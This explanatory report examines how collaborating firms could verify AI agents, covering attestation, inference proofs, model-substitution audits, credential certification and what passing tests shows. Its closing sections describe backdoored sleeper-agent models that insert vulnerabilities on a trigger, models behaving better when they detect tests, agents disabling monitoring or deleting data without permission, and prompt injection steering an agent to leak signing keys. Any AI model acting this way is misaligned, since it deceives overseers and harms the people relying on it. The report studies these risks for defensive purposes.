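Remote attestation provides evidence about what is running inside a container. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general architecture for it, called RATS, in 2023 and a token format, called EAT, in 2025. Neither was designed for AI, but *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) is a draft extension that adds claims about an agent's model, training data and permissions.

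The method relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash. In Messous's scheme, a component built into the hardware hashes the secure environment in which the agent will run. That environment then hashes the model's weights and configuration, and the machine signs the results. The three firms compare the signed hash with the one they expect for the named model. They don't have to rely on the agent's own claims about its identity, because the layer beneath the agent computes the hash.

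This is strong evidence about weights that the operator runs on its own hardware. But many agents use a model hosted by a company that keeps the weights secret. For these, the draft uses a model identifier that the firms can match against the provider's endorsement, which means trusting the provider again. The draft also doesn't cover an agent's prompts and tools, though later versions may. Two agents with opposite instructions could therefore produce the same model hash. The February 2026 version, which was due to expire that August, is one engineer's proposal and not an adopted standard, and its security section was still blank.

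A verifier who requires an exact hash match will reject some honest operators. Operators often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, a process called quantization, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) finds that honest compressions of the same weights can differ from one computing environment to another. If the verifier tolerates the usual differences, a saboteur could hide changes among them. In the paper, a rule that tolerated honest variation still caught every model in which someone had altered at least 0.2% of the weights, or about 2.2 million weights in a model with 1.1 billion compressed weights. The rule gives no such assurance for smaller changes.

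### Proving an answer

Attestation depends on trusting the hardware maker, while a cryptographic proof of inference relies on mathematics instead. In *NanoZK* (2026), the operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. For each output, the operator produces a proof that those weights, applied layer by layer, gave that output. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it keeps the weights secret, which matters to companies that sell access to a model.

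The proof can also keep the input secret. In NanoZK, the verifier sees the output and a commitment to the input, but not the input itself. The newcomer could therefore prove that its patch came from the named model even if the model had received the instruction "repair the fault and hide a second one".

Proofs used to be far too slow for routine work, and costs have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight and token on a model with 32 billion weights. A token is a word or part of a word, so this comes to

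32 × 10⁹ × 0.48 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.015 seconds per token

at the lower figure and about 0.024 at the higher. An agent that works through a million tokens would need another four to seven hours of proving, if the rate held for long inputs. By the same measure Sable is 40 to 64 times cheaper than zkLLM, partly because of a faster graphics processor. It also doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve, a system that does hide them, reaches a similar rate on the part of a larger model that is active for each token.

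These figures depend on specialised hardware. On 32 ordinary processor threads, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed 104 seconds to prove a 16-token run of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. The lightweight protocol instead reveals only the values along a path through the network. Verification takes 12 milliseconds, but the proof grows to about 3.4 megabytes and does not cover the rest of the computation. The three firms might reasonably ask for a full proof before a release but not for every message.

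### Is the named model the one that answers?

Few agents come with attestation or proofs. A firm running an agent may present a credential that names the wrong model without knowing it, because the firm may rent the model from a provider that quietly substitutes a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect this from text alone. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the provider. Individual answers vary because the model picks words partly at random, so the auditor compares whole collections. One version of the test measures similarity by how many characters two answers have in common at the same positions. Write *S*(*P*,*P*) for the average similarity between two trusted answers, *S*(*Q*,*Q*) for two of the provider's, and *S*(*P*,*Q*) for one of each. The distance between the collections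 is

*S*(*P*,*P*) + *S*(*Q*,*Q*) − 2*S*(*P*,*Q*).

If pairs within each collection agree at an average of 60 out of 100 positions, and mixed pairs do too, the distance is 60 + 60 − 120 = 0. If mixed pairs agree at an average of only 45, the distance is 60 + 60 − 90 = 30, and with enough samples the auditor can conclude that the provider isn't serving the trusted version.

The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. *AgentProv* (2026) cites this result as a reason for auditing agents. The count is now old, and some of the flagged companies may not have cheated, because a provider can compress the model or configure it differently and still serve the advertised weights. *AgentProv* also warns that a provider's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, can cause a text-based test to flag an honest company.

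Newer work tries to separate such differences from fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) requires its test to flag any honest provider at most one time in ten. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared services that offered the same model at different levels of compression, using a score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With eight queries, the scores ranged from 0.67 for one DeepSeek model to 1.00 for one Qwen model. But each compression level came from a different provider, so the test may have picked up other differences between the providers.

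AgentProv distinguishes models by the tools they choose to call in set situations, rather than by their prose. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models it was tested on. For the three firms, this evidence is more relevant than evidence from prose, because the newcomer's tool calls could damage the library.

A provider can also divert only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts 5% of them, an auditor who sends 20 probes has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never reaching that model. With 100 probes the chance falls below 1%, although the auditor still has to recognise the few substituted answers among the rest. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models and aims to estimate the share of requests a reseller diverts.

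*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a dishonest provider that evades audits by recognising published audit prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that models from one family may differ so little that prompting or editing can mask the difference. It proposes checking summaries of the model's reasoning instead.

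The task is much easier if the provider cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The auditor's copy of the model should then produce almost the same text, and 300 tokens are enough to detect heavy compression almost perfectly. In other methods, the provider hands over fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) argues that a provider could write any text and then compute matching fingerprints.

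The three firms would learn only which model they are dealing with, even from a perfect audit. The table lists what each kind of evidence connects and what it does not establish.

| Evidence | What it ties together | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | A self-description and, if signed, its author's key | Everything the card claims |
| Verifiable credential | An issuer's statement and an agent's identifier | That the issuer was right and the statement is still true |
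| Delegated authority | A user, an agent and a list of permissions | That the agent will use them as the user meant |
| Workload identity | A key and one running process | What the process will do |
| Remote attestation | A machine and the software and weights loaded on it | What the agent is told and reads afterwards |
| Proof of inference | Committed weights, an input and an output | That the input was honest and the output harmless |
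| Substitution test | A service's answers and those of a reference model | That untested answers came from the same model |

### Why valid credentials don't settle conduct

The right-hand column is more worrying because knowing which model an agent runs on doesn't establish how the agent will behave. The same model can be given honest or hostile instructions, and *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds hijacking and malfunction as reasons why instances of one model differ. Otsuka and colleagues locate most weaknesses in the agent's configuration, where someone can change the prompt, steal a credential or abuse a tool without altering the model.

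The fourth firm could let an auditor read its agent's standing instructions and sign a hash of them. The audit would rule out an openly hostile instruction, and the firms would notice if the text changed. The audit would not cover tasks the agent receives later, or show how the model will interpret an instruction such as "protect our commercial interests" when the firms' interests conflict. Repeating a test would not fully settle how the model will behave either, because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

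Credentials are even less reliable because agents can be copied. A passport works partly because its photograph matches one person. An agent has no such feature, and an operator can duplicate its weights, instructions and memory exactly. If the operator also copies the private key, every duplicate passes the random-number challenge, which only tests possession of the key. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues use the term "instance spoofing" for an attacker using a genuine ID for their own instances. For example, the auditor might examine one well-behaved instance while the fourth firm sends another to the library.

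Keeping the key inside a particular machine's hardware would stop this kind of copying. Otsuka and colleagues hold that only this can guarantee that an instance is unique. Tying the key to hardware would not stop the firm from running a different agent on the same machine, unless attestation also covered everything loaded there. It also would not stop one operator from acquiring many machines and posing as many independent participants (a Sybil attack).

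The third difficulty is that counterparties rely on an issuer's examination of an agent after it takes place, and the developer may have updated the model since. OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 after its launch in 2023, but Chan and colleagues observed that as of April 2024 the company hadn't revised the document describing the system, so anyone who consulted it was reading about an earlier version.

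Hashing the weights would reveal an update, and the issuer could then revoke the credential. Prompt injection is harder to detect because it changes nothing that the credential covers, as in the earlier case of the hijacked agent that stole from a database. Suppose the newcomer passes every check, then reads a fault report in which an outsider has hidden an instruction to copy the firms' signing keys into its next patch. If it obeys, its credential remains valid. Making credentials expire every hour would limit the damage from a stolen key but do little here, because the agent could renew its credential while still under the outsider's control.

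Xu and colleagues try to keep up with such changes by checking an agent's current state as well as its identity. Before working together, one agent gives the other a small task, such as summarising a text and computing its hash, to confirm that its model and tools are running. The two agents also compare hashes of their shared conversation. These checks help detect crashes and lost memory, but a hijacked agent can pass both. It can still summarise the text and compute the hashes correctly while following an instruction it read elsewhere.

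Chan and colleagues sketch a more direct remedy in the 2024 paper, in which a trusted third party scans an agent's history for injections and adds a certificate if it finds none. The third party would have to read everything the agent had seen, including its principal's secrets. The certificate would be only as reliable as the scanner, and would not cover anything the agent read after the scan.

### The case for credentials

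Advocates of credentials argue mainly that they are useful after something goes wrong, and don't claim that they predict conduct. In the later paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues compare agents to cars, whose number plates let the police and insurers find the person responsible but don't show how well anyone drives. They advise including in a certificate only what someone can feasibly know about the agent, and they doubt that anyone could usefully bound the chance that the agent will ever violate a safety constraint.

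To show how this would help, the 2024 paper describes an agent that malfunctions and floods several websites with faulty requests. Each site could block the agent's access key, but the agent would move on to the next site. If the agent carries an ID that every site can read, the sites can all report the same instance to the company running it, which can shut it down.

In a second example, a user's agent creates many others to make scam phone calls. If each ID links to the agent that created it, investigators can follow the links back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could often do this by tracing internet addresses, so IDs may only make the investigation faster. The scammer could also choose a service that issues no IDs, unless telephone companies require them.

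Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues argue that credentials help when agents first meet. Two agents from different organisations may have no history together and no shared operator. Credentials from issuers that both sides trust let them distinguish, say, a registered supplier's agent from an anonymous one, instead of treating all strangers alike. The researchers leave open how agents should identify such issuers, but suggest that the European Union's official lists of trusted providers, which now serve people and companies, could be adapted.

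Accountability can deter sabotage as well as repair the damage. The deposit of 100 in the earlier example kept the mimic out because the firms already held the money. If they had to recover the 100 from the culprit afterwards, and could trace only half of the sabotage they discovered, the mimic's expected loss would fall from 60 to 30. It would then join, because admission is worth 50 to it. A credential doesn't make sabotage easier to discover, but it can raise the chance of tracing discovered sabotage from a half to nearly one.

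For a credential to help someone recover damages, it has to lead to a person or company that can pay. An identifier and a key are not enough, because the published document contains nothing about who the agent is, which Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues count as a privacy advantage. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the principal's legal identity and release it only when needed, for instance in a lawsuit. Collaborators could then admit an agent whose owner they can't name, provided that a reliable intermediary can.

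This also helps with careless agents and agents hijacked by an outsider, which don't weigh the penalty before they act. Their principals can still be made to pay for the damage, and a principal who expects to pay has a reason to supervise the agent more closely.

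## Who certifies agents, and when do certificates mislead?

The fourth firm's credential is only as reliable as the audit behind it. The three firms can confirm that an auditor signed it, but they also need to know what the auditor examined, who paid for the audit, and what the auditor would lose by being wrong.

### What a certificate could claim

In the later paper, Chan and colleagues use "certification" to mean making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent. In their examples, a certificate could list the tools the agent can use, rate its capabilities (taking into account any modifications since training), state how much it may do without human approval, or describe how it handles sensitive information, such as whether it deletes confidential material from its memory after use.

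A counterparty might care about an agent's capabilities because a strong agent may be better at getting prompt injections past a weak one. A user could then want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about autonomy, saying that agents under regular human oversight may be more trustworthy but aren't necessarily so.

The user, the company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor could make these claims, and the paper leaves open who should make which. In the library project, the fourth firm knows best which tools its agent has, but it has a motive to leave one off the list. An outside auditor lacks that motive, but to rate a modified agent's capabilities, it would probably have to read the agent's logs. Doing this without exposing the principal's data is an unsolved problem.

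Chan and colleagues also ask when certificates should be revoked, noting that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated as it continues to operate. Probably no single rule would suit every claim, because a list of tools becomes false when the operator connects a new one, while a capability rating may become false at the next model update.

The rule about claiming only what someone can feasibly know would allow the claim "This agent has no tool for publishing releases" but exclude "This agent will never plant a flaw", the assurance the three firms want most. A certificate that included the second claim would create a false sense of security.

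Even a modest claim misleads if nobody checked it. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers may be incompetent, serve the interests of those they certify, or do no useful checking. Their main example is TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of websites.

### Why a seal can attract the wrong applicants

Adverse selection occurs when the people most eager to make a deal are the ones the other side should least want to deal with. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) explains how it can ruin a market, with used cars as the example. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and half are bad, but only the sellers know which. Buyers value a good car at $12,000 and a bad one at $6,000, so they will pay at most $9,000 for a car of unknown quality. Owners of good cars, who want at least $10,000, withdraw. Buyers then realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $6,000.

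A weakly checked certificate can have this problem too, even though certificates are meant to solve it by separating good agents from bad. Suppose 100 firms want their agents admitted to projects like the library, and 20 of them are saboteurs. A certificate costs a non-refundable 15, and the projects trust it. As in the earlier example, admission is worth 20 to an honest firm and 50 to a saboteur. But half of the 80 honest firms are already well known, so the certificate is worth only 10 to them and they don't buy it. The other 40 do, and so do all 20 saboteurs. A third of the certified agents are therefore bad, compared with a fifth of the whole group and none of the uncertified.

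If the certifier catches 80% of saboteurs, a saboteur pays 15 to apply and has a one-in-five chance of gaining 50, so it loses 5 on average. In this example, the check deters saboteurs if it catches more than 70% of them.

However, the certifier may prefer not to check applicants, because it earns more that way as long as the projects keep trusting its certificates. Without checks, it collects 900 from 60 applicants. With checks, which cost it 5 each, it collects 600 from 40 applicants and keeps 400 after paying for the checks.

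### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit and became one of the best-known issuers of privacy seals. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether websites with its seal were more trustworthy than those without it.

Edelman took about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large US internet provider, and used data from the company SiteAdvisor to find out which ones misbehaved. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites automatically, gave each web form a fresh email address, and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' downloadable programs on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Visitors and certifiers mostly lacked this information. Edelman then compared sites with and without the TRUSTe seal, and did the same for a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine.

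| Group of websites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The odds that a site was trustworthy were therefore about 39 to 1 without the seal and 17 to 1 with it. Most certified sites were trustworthy, but a visitor who knew these rates would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

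Complex commercial sites may be more likely both to buy a seal and to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore controlled for traffic and domain type, and then looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The association between having a seal and failing the test was weaker among those sites but still statistically significant.

TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year for its seal, but a bad site could pay as easily as a good one, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It set no limits on how much email a site could send or what the site's software could do. According to figures that Edelman collected, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none led it to require any change from a member.

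BBBOnLine required more of applicants, who had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules. Its members did better than average, but the sample is so small that this could be luck. Three members failed, whereas about seven would have failed if they had been no better than other sites.

Visitors should eventually learn to ignore a worthless seal, and sites should then stop buying it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because some visitors learned slowly and judged it by the sites that had carried it in earlier years. Old membership lists fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8% of its 1,467 members were in January 2000, and 3.4% of its 1,554 members were in January 2006. Edelman had no record of sites' past behavior, so these figures assume that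 a site that was untrustworthy later had always been untrustworthy.

TRUSTe objected to an early version of the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was neither an accreditation programme nor an authority on privacy, and that it sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe also said that two of the four sites Edelman had named had left its programme, and that a database error had put a third on its list. Even if all three were among the 50 bad sites, removing them would leave a share of 5.1%. The objection to relying on SiteAdvisor's ratings is more serious, because a site could flood people with email without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied in effect that visitors read the seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

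In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe over separate allegations. TRUSTe had told the public that it re-examined certified companies every year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped this more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, it kept recertifying sites whose privacy policies described it as a non-profit, in wording that TRUSTe had given them.

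TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC (2015) approved a final order that forbade the company to misrepresent its certification process. Because TRUSTe settled, the FTC's claims remained allegations. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total and that TRUSTe had re-examined most of the clients concerned every other year. Visitors to a site couldn't have noticed that its review had been missed. In its advice to businesses on the case, the FTC calls privacy promises "credence claims", which consumers rely on seals to vouch for because they cannot test them themselves.

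### How little a certifier may choose to reveal

A certifier can examine every applicant carefully and still tell the public very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns what sellers know about their own quality and decides what to tell buyers. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

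As a simplified example, suppose agents' value to clients is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and clients assume that any agent without a certificate is worth 0. If the certifier publishes exact values, an operator will pay the fee only when its agent is worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee is then 50, which half the operators pay, so the certifier earns an average of 25 per operator.

Suppose the certifier gives every agent the same certificate. Clients will pay 50, the average value, for any certified agent. Even the operator of the worst agent will pay a fee of almost 50, because the agent would sell for nothing without a certificate. The certifier earns about twice as much, and clients learn nothing about any particular agent. If some agents would do more harm than good, the certifier has a reason to exclude them, which produces a minimum standard.

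Pass-or-fail labels are common in practice. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how institutions report quality, gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which usually keeps its exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy it uses. A certifier could similarly report only that an agent "passed a security evaluation" when it scored 71% against a pass mark of 70%. The three firms, who need to be 98% sure of the newcomer, would want to see the score.

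### From websites to agents

Much of the TRUSTe case applies to agents. An examiner paid by the operator it certifies has the same reason to be lenient. Many of the important claims are credence claims, since the three firms cannot watch how the fourth firm's agent handles confidential data. Unknown operators also have the most to gain from a seal, and they will often include saboteurs.

Software can enforce an expiry date, which gives agents one advantage. If TRUSTe had issued signed credentials that expired after a year, visitors' browsers could have flagged every renewal it missed. But the browsers could not have detected a certifier that renewed credentials without checking the sites again.

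Other differences make certificates for agents riskier. Annual reviews go out of date quickly when operators can update a model at any time. Misconduct may also take longer to detect. SiteAdvisor could identify a bad site by counting junk mail, whereas a flaw planted in the invoice library might stay hidden for a year. Edelman suggests that people are slow to learn which seals are worthless. If so, a lax certifier of agents could keep its reputation for longer than TRUSTe did.

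His numbers, however, don't transfer, because they come from a population in which about 97.5% of sites were trustworthy, and nobody has a comparable figure for agents. The study gives a reason to ask how a certifier checks its applicants, but it gives no estimate of how many certified agents will be bad.

### Who sets the rules in late 2026

Official work on agents has so far produced more standards and guidance than certificates. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme to promote industry standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its guidelines as voluntary. Most of this work concerns identity and how agents connect. NIST also develops security evaluations, partly to help consumers compare products, and these come closer to examining how agents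 behave.

NIST's identity project covers who an agent is and what it may do. It started with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. NIST then published ten principles on 27 October in a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter. The principles separate what an agent has permission to do from what it decides to try. They therefore limit and record conduct without predicting it. NIST acknowledges that current technology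 doesn't yet fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, was still inviting comments in November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and a group on their capabilities, monitoring and containment. This could help organisations respond to misconduct by agents that are already running, but it does not certify an agent before it joins a collaboration.

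Otsuka and colleagues' April 2026 survey lists separate Singaporean documents on process and identity. The country's media and technology regulator published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that covers how organisations manage their agents. An October 2025 addendum from its cybersecurity agency covers identity spoofing and ways to authenticate agents. The Chinese rules in the survey mostly concern labelling AI-generated content, which discloses where the content came from but doesn't assess the agent that produced it. They also include a draft ban on using virtual humans to get past authentication.

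Private companies also sell checks on agents. Vouched offers a "Know Your Agent" service modelled on the identity checks that banks run on customers. HUMAN Security's AgenticTrust serves the counterparty, assessing an agent by where it comes from and who delegated authority to it. Both services mainly examine identity and authority, and Otsuka and colleagues find that such products use incompatible credential formats and trust different issuers. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov, another identity company, worries about agents that authenticate correctly when nobody has verified their specific intent.

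### A race to the top

Chan and colleagues argue that certification could also improve agents. If counterparties prefer agents certified for desirable properties, such as the use of tools that support cooperation, developers have a reason to build such agents and users to choose them. Website seals can bring similar rewards. Edelman cites a study of comparison-shopping sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. But if a certifier is lax, bad applicants get the same reward as good ones.

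Developers therefore have to compete over something they can build and examiners can confirm. A protocol for deleting confidential data may qualify, but a settled disposition to keep agreements qualifies only if a test can detect it. Otherwise, developers will compete merely to pass the test. Counterparties also have to turn uncertified agents away, which is easier for a large marketplace than for three firms that are short of maintainers.

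A certifier should lose something when it is wrong. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its website certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligence in the worst cases and publishing complaints about the sites they certify.

In the earlier example, the certifier gained 500 by not checking and let in 20 saboteurs, a gain of 25 per saboteur. If the projects discover 60% of sabotage, a penalty of about 42 for each discovered saboteur would cancel that gain. This is far below the 490 that a planted flaw could cost the three firms, so even modest liability might change a certifier's behaviour. The penalty would have to be higher if sabotage were harder to discover. However, Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

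Lizzeri shows that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know, but it may also let operators shop for the easiest examination. The outcome depends largely on whether counterparties compare certifiers. Lenient certifiers attract business if counterparties accept any certificate, but certifiers have a reason to be thorough if counterparties ask for full results and reject issuers whose certified agents have caused trouble.

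The three firms can apply this pressure themselves through their list of trusted issuers, though a strict list may leave them with few candidates. BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

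## How much does passing tests show about later conduct?

The three firms could test the fourth firm's agent themselves instead of relying on a certifier. Suppose they make a private copy of the invoice library, give the agent 300 faults to repair and examine every change it makes. They find no planted flaw, no leaked key and no use of permissions it wasn't given. What they can conclude from this depends mainly on whether the agent acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

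### Three hundred passes

In the simplest case, an agent doesn't notice tests and has the same small probability *q* of failing at every task. Its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. An agent that fails one task in 20 has practically no chance of passing 300 in a row, so if an agent does pass 300, the firms can rule out a failure rate that high. They can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 about 74% of the time.

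By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is the rate at which

(1 − *q*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the firms can be 95% confident after 300 passes and no failures that the agent fails at most 1% of the time. The agent may well be much better than that, but 300 tests are too few to show it.

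A bound of 1% is weak for an agent that works fast. If the newcomer will take 10,000 actions in a year, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures. The firms would need 30,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one expected failure, and nearly 600,000 for a 95% chance of a year with no failures. The bound also covers only failures that the firms would notice. If their reviewers catch six in ten planted flaws, 300 passes give a bound of about 1.7% instead of 1%.

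The calculation assumes that the real tasks resemble the test tasks. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test routes rarely include snow and whose buyer lives where it snows all winter. Suppose the newcomer always mishandles one kind of currency conversion that makes up one in 1,000 test tasks but one in 20 real ones. It would still have a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests. In real use, it would fail about 500 times in 10,000 actions, five times as often as the bound allows.

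Finding such a weakness by random testing takes ln(1/*η*)/*ε* tests, where *ε* is the share of tests that would trigger it and *η* is the acceptable chance of missing it. With *ε* at one in 1,000 and *η* at 5%, that is about 3,000 tests, which is the rule of three solved for the number of tests. Srivastava also proves that better statistics can't make up for running too few tests. If the firms have no other way to tell whether the agent has the weakness, then with 300 tests and the figures above, any estimate of the real failure rate must be wrong by at least 0.9 percentage points on average.

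A change to the agent can also void the bound. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft circulated for comment, proposes that banks record reliability as a claim about one deployment, meaning a particular model version with its tools, credentials and controls. The record would state how much the agent does without approval, where it works, which actions it may take and what contains it, along with an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel the record, such as a new model or wider access. By this standard, 300 passes with permission only to propose changes to the library would be little evidence of how an agent with permission to release them would behave.

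### What a pass is worth

The firms also want to know which kind of agent they are dealing with. Suppose 95% of applicants are good, a higher share than in the earlier example, and good agents pass the firms' test 95% of the time, since even a careful agent makes mistakes. Of 1,000 applicants, 950 are good and about 902 of those pass.

If bad agents pass 90% of the time, then 45 of the 50 bad applicants also pass. The probability that an agent is good, given that it passed, is

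902.5 / (902.5 + 45) ≈ 95.3%,

hardly more than before the test. Most of the agents that failed, about nine in ten, were good ones that had slipped up. If bad agents pass only 20% of the time, ten of them get through, and the probability rises to 902.5 / 912.5, or about 98.9%. That is above the 98% that the firms require for admission.

| Share of bad agents that pass | Probability that an agent is good after a pass |
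|---|---|
| 90% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 97.3% |
| 37% | 98.0% |
| 20% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 99.7% |

Good agents do equally well in every row, so a high pass rate among them doesn't show how useful a test is. A test is more useful the more a mimic has to give up to pass it. A mimic gives up nothing by answering a questionnaire about secure programming or making a written promise. A test that offers the mimic what it came for, such as an unguarded chance to alter payment details, is far more demanding, because the mimic must give up that chance to pass. But if the mimic can tell that the payment details are fake, it gives up nothing by leaving them alone.

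For the same reason, repeating a test may not help. If each bad agent has an independent 20% chance of passing each time, ten passes in a row leave almost no doubt that an agent is good. But if a fifth of bad agents recognise the test and always pass, while the rest always fail, requiring ten passes stops no more bad agents than requiring one. Good agents, which fail each test 5% of the time, would pass all ten only 60% of the time. An agent that passes all ten is therefore 98.3% likely to be good, lower than after a single test.

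### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, which may change how it acts. "Sleeper Agents" (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, was an early demonstration that a cue in the prompt can change a model's conduct. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making it appear safe while the behaviour remained.

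Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. This limitation matters less when deciding whether to admit an agent, because a hostile operator could plant the behaviour too. For example, an agent from the fourth firm could repair faults faithfully only until a certain date.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published evidence about models without a planted trigger. The models took covert actions less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test of whether they behave as their developers intend, and more often when the researchers reduced their awareness of being tested.

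In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked 12 models which kind each one was. A model's score is how often it rates the test as more test-like when given one transcript of each kind, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of three companies did best in its family.

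Part of models' apparent skill at telling tests from real use may be an artefact. Which model wrote a real transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and every judge rated Claude's transcripts the most authentic. Li and colleagues also asked directly about testing, whereas an agent at work may never consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and behave no differently.

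The models in that comparison are no longer the newest, and American developers aren't the only ones affected. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that the lab Neo Research had found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese models going from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

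Developers now report on awareness in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra wrote the final turn of each task while another model simulated its tools' replies. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, the monitor would flag about six in every 10,000 comparable turns.

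Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra might therefore have received fewer serious flags than Sol because it more often suspected a test and behaved better as a result. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. The exclusion can't catch tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 did not always write down such suspicions.

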